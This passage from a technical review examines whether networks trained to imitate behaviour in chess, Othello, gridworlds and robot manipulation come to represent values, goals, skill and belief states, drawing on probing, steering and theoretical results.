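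Some researchers train networks to predict value directly. Allie's separate value output learned only from game results, and its estimates predicted results about as well as those of the chess engine Stockfish after a search of a million positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained to predict Stockfish's action values, using about 15 billion engine evaluations from 10 million games. These networks show that supervised prediction can produce good value estimates, but not that such estimates emerge when value isn't a training target.

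### Inferring skill and goals

Real records rarely include β. Suppose a player is equally likely to have β = 1 or β = 10. If the player chooses the worst of the three moves, the probability that β is 10 falls to 10 percent. If the player chooses the best, it rises only to 62 percent. A predictor can therefore also use value information to estimate a player's skill from how good the earlier moves were.

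Without evidence about β, the best prediction is a 15 percent chance of the worst move, which is too high for the strong player and too low for the weak one. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) observed this kind of averaging in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, where they trained two otherwise matched networks on human games and gave only one the clock as input. When players had less than 5 percent of their time left, they blundered in 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 11.4 percent for the network with the clock and 9.5 percent for the one without it. When players had plenty of time, the network without the clock played worse than they did. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock false inputs suggesting plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same low-time positions fell to 9.0 percent.

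Earlier moves also help predict the next one. In *Otter* (2026), adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a network that saw only the position. The gain could come from inferring the player's skill, but earlier moves can also reveal a plan or where the player's attention is.

The same reasoning covers goals and mistaken beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models a noisy-rational agent that acts on the state it believes it is in, and applies Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal and beliefs from its actions. This inference can fail, since the first steps of a path fit several explanations and strongly irrational routes would break the link between actions and goals (*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, 2026). Even a perfect account of past behavior may not be enough to predict what an agent would do elsewhere.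 Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive limits on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), assuming that a world model guides the agent.

### Belief states in transformers

An ideal predictor handles hidden variables by keeping a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. Write the belief as a row vector η. Let T(x) be a matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing token x. After x appears, the belief becomes

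η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to x.

A belief state can hold more information than predicting the next token requires. For example, a process might write two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must retain it to predict the third.

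Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained one transformer on this process and another on a process with three hidden states. They computed the ideal belief for each input and fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs. The ideal beliefs for the three-state process form a fractal, which the map recovered from the last layer. The fractal appeared gradually during training, held up on inputs not used for the fit, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs. For the two-bit process, the full belief state was spread across the layers, with no single layer holding all of it. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

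According to an earlier theorem, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token, can predict as well as possible only if it keeps everything from the past that helps predict the future. For transformers, which can reread earlier tokens, this is only a hypothesis. The linear form is not necessary either, since someone hand-built a transformer that solves the two-bit task without it. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and did not test whether the networks perform Bayesian updating.

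These results matter for value because expected return is linear in belief. If hidden state i has an expected return Vᵢ, the value is Σ ηᵢVᵢ. The 36 percent chance of winning after an opening D, when either of two players may be writing, was an average of this kind. If a network represents its belief state linearly, a linear probe could therefore read a value from it even if no demonstrator cared about that reward. Such a probe would show that the network tracks the process, but not that it tracks success in particular. A belief state also needs to keep only the distinctions that affect later tokens, so the ideal predictor of the even-handed player can ignore the number of U's unless a result token at the end depends on that number.

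### World-model theorems and values

A separate line of work examines what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that takes a goal as input, in a fully observed environment where every state can be reached from every other. The agent achieves each goal, which may contain a sequence of up to n subgoals, with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

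The proof recovers the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose that some action leads to state s′ with unknown probability P. The agent must commit either to seeing s′ at most k times in a given number of tries or to seeing it more often. A capable agent picks the likelier option. If it switches at about k = 30 in 100 tries, P is about 0.3. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

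which is about 0.105 when P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1. A second theorem shows that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals reveal nothing about P.

The earlier paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The proof assumes the agent's utility function is known and excludes tasks in which the agent's actions affect the environment, so it does not cover chess. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose with some randomness and observe only part of their environment. Allowing randomness matters for next-token predictors because they usually sample their outputs.

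The 2025 theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it would cover a network that imitates a capable agent across all the required goals, but not one that has only copied players pursuing a single goal. The theorem is not about values, though a researcher can calculate a value function by planning with the recovered probabilities and a goal. This means the value can be computed from the policy, but it doesn't show that the value can be decoded from activations. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

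*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to values. If two options succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, an agent with a regret of 5 percent, meaning it falls 5 percent short of the best possible success rate, chooses the worse option 10 percent of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore rank clearly different options correctly. Bets on whether an event will happen don't determine its probability, because 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same bet. The probability can be recovered by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 1 percent, the recovered probabilities have a mean squared error of at most 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. These probabilities are the values of fixed plans, with a reward of 1 for success. A draw offer resembles such a lottery, so the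 response to it gives information about the level of a value that ordinary moves don't.

Nayebi also proves that an agent with low enough regret can't store two histories as the same memory if they call for opposite, confident bets. The agent's memory must therefore contain some value-related information when its tasks demand it, although the theorem doesn't establish its form. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the memory to keep distinctions that the tasks never test.

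### Cheaper ways to predict

A predictor may not need values even when the demonstrator has goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) predicts behavior by inferring short programs that could have produced it. This method doesn't have to consider every possible goal, and it also covers everyday routines that don't maximize any reward.

Chess provides some evidence that predicting human moves depends more on learning patterns than on evaluating positions accurately. In the noisy-rational model, the most likely move at any positive β is the one with the highest Q, so a strong engine's top choice should be the best single guess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), Stockfish's choice matched human moves at most 41 percent of the time, while the Maia networks, trained on human games, reached 51 to 53 percent. Adding a small tree search to Maia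 lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. If values drive these players' moves, they must be the values the players perceive, including their errors. Maia became more accurate as the gap between the two best moves grew, as the noisy-rational model predicts. But when a position has only one good move, that move is often an obvious recapture, which a network could learn as a pattern. For players rated 2300 and above, search improved Allie's accuracy, so the actual consequences of moves may explain more of what experts do.

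Knowing the action values Q can reduce a predictor's average loss by at most the conditional mutual information I(A; Q | F), where A is the next action and F is the set of features the predictor already uses as well as possible. This quantity measures how much learning Q reduces uncertainty about A once F is known. It is zero if the demonstrator moves at random, as in the games used to train Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It is also zero if the demonstrator is fully scripted and F already includes the script. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about A that remains once F is known, so it is small if simple patterns in F already predict most choices.

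A network with limited capacity should learn whatever reduces its loss most. Only about 0.5 percent of the positions in Dziwniel and Lu's test set were resignations. Predicting all of them perfectly, rather than always predicting the average rate, would reduce the loss by at most 0.03 per position. In the example at β = 10, learning the differences between moves reduced it by ten times as much. So a small network may learn which moves are better long before it learns who is winning. A larger one may learn both, especially if the records include results.

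### Predictions to test

Researchers can test this account by training identical networks on the same game, each with demonstrators of a different known β. At β = 0, with no result tokens, probes should find no more value information than in an untrained network. As β rises, they should find more information about the differences in value between moves. At very high β, predicting a move requires little beyond identifying the best one, so information about the sizes of those differences may decrease.

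Networks trained only on moves should represent advantages more reliably than V. Adding resignations, draw offers or results to the records should make V easier to decode, even if the moves stay the same. If some players are trying to lose, the estimate of V should depend on the goal the network has inferred, and it should change sign partway through a game as evidence about the player's goal accumulates.

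Steering can test whether a network represents V separately from the advantages of individual moves. If the network has a direction for V alone, moving activations along it should change how often the network resigns or accepts a draw, but barely change the odds among ordinary moves. Moving activations along a direction for one move's advantage should change those odds. Ablating the advantage directions should raise the loss more in unfamiliar positions than in common openings, where the network can rely on memorized moves.

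## Goals and success in imitation-trained agents

Researchers can test this account directly with simulated agents and robots, because they know what a demonstrator was trying to do and whether it succeeded, and can leave both out of the training data. One group looked for representations of the demonstrators' goals in networks trained only to predict behavior, and another looked for representations of eventual success in robot controllers.

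### Hidden goals in recorded behavior

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google, 2025) trained networks from scratch on recordings of agents that had to visit colored cells in a set order. In the simpler environment, the agent moves one cell at a time on a 7-by-7 grid with eight colored cells and four walls, and stepping on a color out of order ends the episode. In the harder one, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a smaller grid by applying torques to its eight joints. The network trained on the simpler environment's recordings was a transformer, and the one trained on the robot's recordings was a state-space model, which carries a memory from step to step.

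The recordings contain what the agent observed and did, with no rewards, goals or task descriptions. Writing oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action, the loss for one recording is

L(θ) = − Σₜ [ log p_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) + λ log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ) ]

The first term is the imitation loss. The second trains the network to predict what the agent will observe next, with a weight λ of at most 0.01 for the grid and 10 for the robot. In the grid, observation prediction helped the networks form usable representations of goals, and some networks formed none when λ was very low. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this failure is specific to their environment. But the networks learned how the world responds as well as what the agents did, so the experiment doesn't establish that copying actions alone is enough.

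Values played a part in producing the data, although the predictors themselves never received a reward. For the grid, the researchers calculated shortest paths by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the goal as the Bellman equation does. For the robot, they trained a demonstrator with RL and gave it hints about which direction to go.

Each grid task is a sequence of three subgoals, and each subgoal is one of four fixed pairs of colors. Kobayashi and colleagues fitted a linear probe at every layer of the six-layer transformer to identify the agent's current subgoal. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent around the middle. Guessing would score roughly 25 percent, because the four subgoals occur equally often in the list of training tasks. Even an ideal observer would score well below 100 percent, because an agent's first steps often fit several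 destinations. The probability that the probe gave to the correct subgoal grew as the agent moved and gave more evidence, as expected if the network keeps a belief state over hidden goals.

The least-trained network probed had already trained for 16,000 steps, so there is no untrained baseline. The weak results in the early layers partly make up for this, since they show that a linear probe can't recover much from the input alone. Probe accuracy near the output fell in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, perhaps because the last layer comes to hold mainly the information needed to choose the next action.

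### Switching goals on from inside

To test whether these activations affect behavior, the researchers froze the network and inserted a small controller at one layer. The controller is a matrix U that changes the activation h to h + Uh. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, whereas here the added vector depends on the activation. Using recordings labeled with subgoals, they trained one matrix per subgoal to make the network predict the actions of an agent pursuing that subgoal. Then they let the network act, switching the matrices on by hand in the right order.

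The test tasks were longer than the training tasks and combined the subgoals in new ways. In the grid, the test had six subgoals instead of three, and none of its five transitions between subgoals appeared in the training tasks. Without controllers, the network would complete such a task about once in a million attempts. With them, it had a high success rate, but only when the controllers were near the middle of the network. A single matrix stays on for many steps while the network picks each move and avoids the walls, so the network probably supplies much of the skill needed to reach a subgoal. The labeled training could also have added some of that skill.

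In a further experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the labels and added a second network, the metacontroller, which selected the matrices and set when they changed. They trained it only to improve the frozen network's predictions, and gave it the whole recording during training. Its switches lined up almost perfectly with the agent's changes of subgoal. When the researchers trained both networks together instead, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that earlier training on prediction had already organized the frozen network around subgoals.

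The controllers found without labels were unreliable on their own. In new layouts, activating the "go to blue" controller partway through an episode raised the robot's rate of reaching blue from 23 to 36 percent. For a transition that never occurs in the training tasks, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. The controllers were more useful when RL learned to choose among them. This approach learned the long tasks from a single reward at the end, while ordinary RL fine-tuning of the same network did not learn them within a million episodes.

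This experiment found goals and multi-step actions, but nobody probed for a scalar value such as the number of steps remaining or the chance of finishing. The grid demonstrators normally followed shortest paths, which corresponds to a very high β in the noisy-rational model, so predicting their moves required information about which moves shorten the path but not about how long the path was. A value is computable in the usual sense, since a researcher could run the network many times and count the completed tasks. The current subgoal is decodable. The controllers show that activations in the middle layers govern behavior over many steps, but the researchers trained them separately from the probes. Probes worked from the middle layers onward, while control worked best at the middle, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network uses the information that the probes read.

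The goal is also easier to read than to change in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) studied it on LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tasks that share one scene. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's activations at layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 attempts. Fixed vectors and one-time replacements of activations at layers 12 to 20 never did so in 158 attempts, although a probe could still read the goal from layer 32. After the middle layers, redirecting the robot required overwriting the activations for every action token, which worked in 15 of 18 attempts at layer 24.

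OpenVLA receives its goal in the instruction, so this result is weaker evidence than the grid experiment that a model can infer a goal. It is better evidence that the model uses its representation of the goal, because changing the representation changed the task. The decoded goal also wasn't always what the operator wanted. The probe gave much the same reading whether the instruction was to do a task or not to do it, and the robot did the forbidden task 79 percent of the time.

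### Eventual success in robot policies

Zhang and colleagues, whose robot study appeared earlier as an example of probing, looked for something closer to a value. They collected 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at the LIBERO-Goal tasks. For a successful attempt that lasted T steps, they labeled the frame at step t with

vₜ = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

and they labeled every frame of a failed attempt with zero. The last frame of a success therefore has the value 1, and a frame 100 steps earlier has 0.37. This is the discounted return from a single attempt, with a reward of 1 for finishing, and not the average that defines a state value. Zhang and colleagues accordingly call their target "value-like" and don't claim that the estimates satisfy a Bellman equation.

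They passed the frames through several frozen models and fitted a linear probe to each. The table gives R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains, for new attempts at familiar tasks and for tasks not in the probe's training data.

| Source of features | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (robot policy) | 0.756 | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.755 | 0.549 |
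| π0.5 (robot policy) | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| SmolVLA (robot policy) | 0.703 | 0.526 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| π0 (robot policy) | 0.304 | 0.070 |
| Robot's own joint and position readings | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Fraction of the attempt elapsed | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Identity of the task | −0.001 | −0.002 |

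Eventual success is clearly decodable from most of these policies. The bottom rows also show that the probe isn't relying only on the task's identity or how much of the attempt has passed.

The table doesn't show that the information about outcomes came from imitation. DINOv2 learned from images and CLIP from images with captions, and neither learned to imitate a robot. On familiar tasks, the best robot policy beats the random projection by 0.199, and DINOv2 beats it by 0.133, about two thirds as much. Part of the gap between them may be an artifact, since each figure for a robot policy is the best of several layers. On unseen tasks, the best features in OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 came from the part that processes images, before the layers that combine them with language. π0, which also learned by imitation, did worse than the random projection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features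 specialized for producing actions lose information about outcomes. If so, imitation can remove this information as well as preserve it.

The matched comparison described earlier, between frames from the same task and time step, is more demanding. Ten versions of the probe for π0.5, each tested on 4,605 pairs, ordered the frames correctly 92 percent of the time on average. But if one robot has pushed the plate almost to its destination at step 60 while another is still reaching for it, a probe could order the two frames correctly from the plate's position, which any good image model could supply. Zhang and colleagues report this test only for π0.5, so the result can't be compared with CLIP, DINOv2 or a random projection.

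A value should also depend on the goal, so they kept the image and replaced the instruction with one from another task. The probe's score changed, but in no consistent direction. One probe scored the original instruction higher in 54 percent of cases, and a second, differing only in its random seed, did so in 45 percent. The first probe's results also varied by task, from 91 percent on the wine-rack task to 9 percent on opening the top drawer. The instruction therefore affects the features, but the score doesn't behave like an estimate of success at the instructed task.

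Probes for π0.5 also generalized poorly on another benchmark, RobotWin. They explained 83 to 87 percent of the variance on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks they did worse than always predicting the average. These probes may have learned signs of success specific to particular scenes.

### Selecting actions with a simulator

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to choose actions, and reported that success on a plate-pushing task rose from 26.7 percent with greedy decoding, in which the robot carries out the policy's own output, to 44.3 percent with a selection program. The program drew 16 candidate action sequences from the policy and tried the first five actions of each in a simulator, which it reset after each trial. If any candidates completed the task, the program chose among them by probe score. Otherwise, it put the simulator's reward and the probe score on a common scale and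 chose the candidate with the highest sum.

Random selection is the better comparison, because it also drew 16 candidates and committed to five actions at a time.

| Task | Greedy | Random | Probe and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, the program succeeded in 53 more of the 300 attempts than greedy decoding did, but random selection gained 21 of those without any estimate of value. The other 32 came from the probe, the reward and the success checks together. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version with the simulator's information and no probe, so we can't tell how many of the 32 came from the probe. A program that can check in advance which candidates complete the task should beat random selection even with a useless probe. But if the simulator's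 reward stays at zero until the task is complete, most of the earlier choices depended on the probe alone, and it may account for much of the improvement.

Of the three claims, this study supports only the claim that eventual success is decodable. It doesn't compute a value from the policies' output probabilities, or test whether the policies use the decoded information by steering them along the probe's direction. Every model saw the same recorded attempts, so the probes estimate how those attempts ended, and a policy that took over from the same frame might do better or worse.

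### What action training adds

A fairer test of imitation compares a robot policy with the model it was built on. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, its underlying vision-language model. They used linear probes to predict the fraction of time remaining in a successful demonstration, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On new successful attempts, linear probes explained 83 percent of the variance in this fraction for π0.5 and 69 percent for PaliGemma.

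Bhardwaj and colleagues also turned the probes into failure detectors, which raise an alarm when estimated progress lags behind the usual schedule. The detector for π0.5 gave a failed attempt a higher alarm score than a successful one 93 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for PaliGemma. They attribute the difference to learning from actions.

That is plausible but not settled, because π0.5 had also been fine-tuned on 5,000 demonstrations that covered the tested tasks, and PaliGemma hadn't. Familiarity with the scenes could explain some of its advantage. Results from Robometer, a model trained to score videos of robots, count against this explanation. Even after fine-tuning on the same tasks, though with just 600 attempts, it explained only 76 percent of the variance and scored 81 percent at detecting failures. Most of the information was available without action training, since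 PaliGemma came within five points of π0.5 at detecting failures. All of these results concern decoding, since the detector operates outside the policy.

How far ahead a policy is trained to predict may matter more than whether it is trained by imitation. Robot policies usually output a short block of actions at once. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su et al., 2026) found that in ordinary policies of this kind, the internal state after producing a block was nearly a copy of the input, and pointed out that nothing in the loss required it to differ. When a second loss required this state to predict the following block of actions without new images, future object positions became easier to decode, and average success on six real-world tasks rose from 77.0 to 86.3 percent. This fits the argument that networks learn about the future to the extent that doing so lowers their loss, though future positions aren't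 values either.

An action value depends on both the current state and a candidate action. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, study probes that combine the two. The probes predict a physical quantity, such as an object's height, after a candidate sequence of actions u from state x. The prediction is λ(x)·γ(u), where λ(x) is the network's representation of the state and γ(u) is a probe direction that depends on the actions. If the predicted quantity were itself a value, this would be an action value that a linear probe could read. The paper proves that suitable representations exist under certain conditions, though training may not find them. But in OpenVLA-OFT, linear probes and linear steering of this kind were competitive with more flexible nonlinear methods. So at least some information about the consequences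 of actions seems to be accessible in an imitation-trained policy.

### Progress estimates from vision-language models

The good results for CLIP and PaliGemma raise the question of whether a model can judge a robot's progress without robot training or a reward model. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) treated this as next-token prediction, asking a vision-language model to write a progress figure for each frame of a video. Showing the model the frames in order didn't produce meaningful estimates, so the method shuffles them. The model then has to look at each frame instead of writing steadily rising numbers.

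*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the video up to step t, followed by a statement that the robot completes a given task, and uses the log-probability that the next word is "True" instead of a written number. This resembles the result tokens of the previous section, but "True" indicates that the task is already complete, so its log-probability is closer to a measure of progress than to the chance of eventual success.

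On 497 successful attempts at 113 real-world tasks, the scores from Qwen3-VL-8B had a rank correlation of 0.942 with the order of the frames, compared with 0.316 for the shuffling method using the same model. Any score that rose steadily with time would get a perfect 1 on this measure, so other tests matter more. When Chen and colleagues paired videos with the wrong instructions, the average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, making that answer about 29 times less likely. A time-based shortcut doesn't explain this drop. To separate 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones, they combined the rise in the score over the video with a yes-or-no question about the whole video. This method gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one 94 percent of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 97 percent with a 32-billion-parameter one.

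There is good evidence that vision-language models can estimate progress without training on robot rewards. The evidence that they can do so without any RL is weaker, because Chen and colleagues used released models whose post-training may have included RL. The experiments support only one of the three claims, that the estimate can be computed from the output probabilities when a researcher asks for it. They don't look for the estimate in the activations or test whether the model uses it when nobody asks.

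The ability is also fragile. Wrapping the same question in a chat format cut Qwen3-VL-8B's average rank correlation from 0.945 to 0.500. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models and found that they struggled to estimate progress from a single observation without the preceding video. When an attempt fails, an estimate of success has to differ from a measure of elapsed time, but *D&A* (2026) reports that existing methods often find progress in failed attempts. This is partly because they assume the attempt will succeed or rank the frames only against one another.

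## What Othello and chess move predictors represent

Most of the robot policies in the previous section were built on models that had already learned from images and text, which makes it hard to tell what imitation added. Board games avoid this problem because researchers can train a network from scratch on recorded moves. They can choose moves from players with no aim, people trying to win, or an engine that nearly always finds the best move. They can also check any position against exact rules or a strong engine.

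### Othello-GPT and random play

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs flip to the player's color. The player with more discs at the end wins. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far, without giving it the board or the rules. Their main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves.

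Othello-GPT is a useful control case because no player in its training games was trying to win. If ten moves are legal and equally likely, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 10 percent, for a loss of 2.30 nats, regardless of who is ahead. Tracking the board helps the model reach that loss because the board determines which moves are legal, but estimating who will win can't lower it further.

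The network learned which moves are legal. Its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy only on games that didn't begin with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer for each network, including one trained on a much smaller set of championship games.

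| Training games | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games, about 112,000 | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games, 20 million | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on a network with random weights, so its low error rate on the trained network is good evidence that the trained network had learned to track the board. The low error rate also seemed to show that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

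Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they labeled discs as black or white. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and no single direction stands for black throughout the game. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 61.8 percent for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

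Both groups also tested whether the network uses this information. They changed the activations to flip the color of one disc in the probe's output, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed). Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 by adjusting the activations repeatedly until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 just by adding the linear probe's direction at each layer. Othello-GPT therefore uses the board information in its activations to choose moves.

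The network doesn't rely on its board representation alone, however. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, it had often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Most squares are occupied by then, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors, which suggests that several mechanisms operate at once.

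A network may also need to infer a hidden feature of a game without needing to know who is winning. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on Othello games played under different sets of rules, and fits probes to the probability that a particular set is in force given the moves so far. Tracking this probability, which is a belief state of the kind described earlier, would lower the loss even if every player moved at random.

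Even so, a value probe might appear to succeed on Othello-GPT. If a linear formula can recover whether each disc is "mine" or "yours", adding the formulas for all 64 squares gives a linear formula for the difference in discs, which decides the winner at the end of the game. A probe trained to predict the winner from late positions could therefore do well on a network that had learned only the rules. The same problem arises in chess, where a count of the pieces, weighted by their values, is a good indicator of who is ahead.

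### Chess-GPT's board and skill estimates

The championship network was trained on games that people were trying to win, but there were few of them, and its top predicted move was illegal 5 percent of the time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the weaker results on human games came from a lack of data. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. These networks, known as Chess-GPT, read a game one character at a time and predict the next character.

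The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish, which is roughly equal to a player rated 1300 Elo. Memorized games can't explain this, because by the tenth turn all 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data.

Linear probes of the trained network identified the contents of each square with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen picked a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. After this edit, the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece 92 percent of the time, up from 41 percent without the edit. The edit also blurred the representation of nearby pieces.

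Human games contain information that random games lack, including how good the players are, and an estimate of skill helps to predict moves. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen then tried to change the estimate with a steering vector, which he computed by averaging the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The table shows the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish over 5,000 games in each condition, with a draw counting as half a win.

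| Starting position | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After random openings, adding skill raised the score by a factor of 2.6. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the network continues in the same style. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Normal games left less room to improve, and the gain of 2.7 points may be slightly inflated because Karvonen reports the best of several steering settings.

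Skill measures how well the players choose their moves, not who is winning. After 20 random moves, one side may be far ahead even though the moves make both players look weak. When a grandmaster loses a queen through one careless move, their chance of winning falls sharply, but their earlier moves are still evidence of a strong player. In the noisy-rational model, skill corresponds to β and the chance of winning to V, and either can change without the other.

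The steering result still shows that Chess-GPT has some information about which moves are better. In the earlier example with three moves, raising β from 1 to 10 raised the probability of the best move from 37 to 60 percent. A network can make this kind of change only if it has such information. Steering didn't change Chess-GPT's weights, so the information was there before Karvonen added the vector. It could be estimated advantages, or patterns such as "strong players recapture here". Neither would require an estimate of who is winning.

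### Strong play from copying moves

Good play does not by itself show that a network has learned a value function, even when the network plays better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report such a case in *Transcendence*. They trained networks on Lichess games by players rated no higher than a chosen limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, but a third, with a limit of 1500, did not surpass its training players.

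The improvement depended on sampling at a low temperature, which means dividing the logits by a number below 1 to make the most likely move even more likely. Suppose each of ten players finds the best move in 60 percent of positions and otherwise makes a mistake that few of the others share. A network that predicts their moves perfectly gives the best move a probability of about 0.6. If it always plays its most likely move, it plays the best move every time, although it has only learned how often the players choose each move. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, and prove that in their setting an exact imitator can't beat the best of its teachers without low-temperature sampling.

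The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 made the network choose Stockfish's top move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but the gains were much larger in a few positions. So we can't tell from a network's playing strength whether it evaluates positions.

To see what explicit value training adds, we can compare three networks from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, all trained on Stockfish's evaluations. The first predicts the action value of a given move, the second predicts the value of a position, and the third copies Stockfish's best move. The first two are trained value functions. The table gives their playing strength in Elo points relative to the third.

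| Training target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 0 | 0 |

Each game yields about 30 times as many action values as state values or best moves, because most positions have many legal moves. When trained on 40 million examples each, the models that predicted action values and state values played about equally well, and both beat the model that predicted best moves by roughly 250 Elo points. That lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81 percent.

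This comparison favors the value networks because they run once for every legal option to choose a move, while the copying network runs only once. The state-value network also relies on a program that supplies the position after each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* suggests that much of the gap between copying and state values may come from training the copying network on the best move alone, without information about the other moves.

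Another of its experiments supports this suggestion. Two networks were trained on nearly the same number of positions, one to predict state values and the other to copy the best moves. They found Stockfish's first choice at similar rates, 58.5 and 56.7 percent respectively. But the state-value network's ranking of all the legal moves had a rank correlation of 0.215 with Stockfish's, compared with 0.116 for the copying network. A demonstrator that always plays the best move has a very high β, and a network can't learn from its choices whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses a queen. Human players make small mistakes more often than large ones, so their moves could teach a network more about the order of the alternatives, even though the moves themselves are worse.

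### Human-move predictors with trained value outputs

The networks that predict human chess moves best might seem the natural place to look for learned values. On a shared test set of 884,049 positions, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report the following accuracy:

| Network | Human moves predicted | Sees earlier positions or moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |
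| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| Maia | 51.6% | No |

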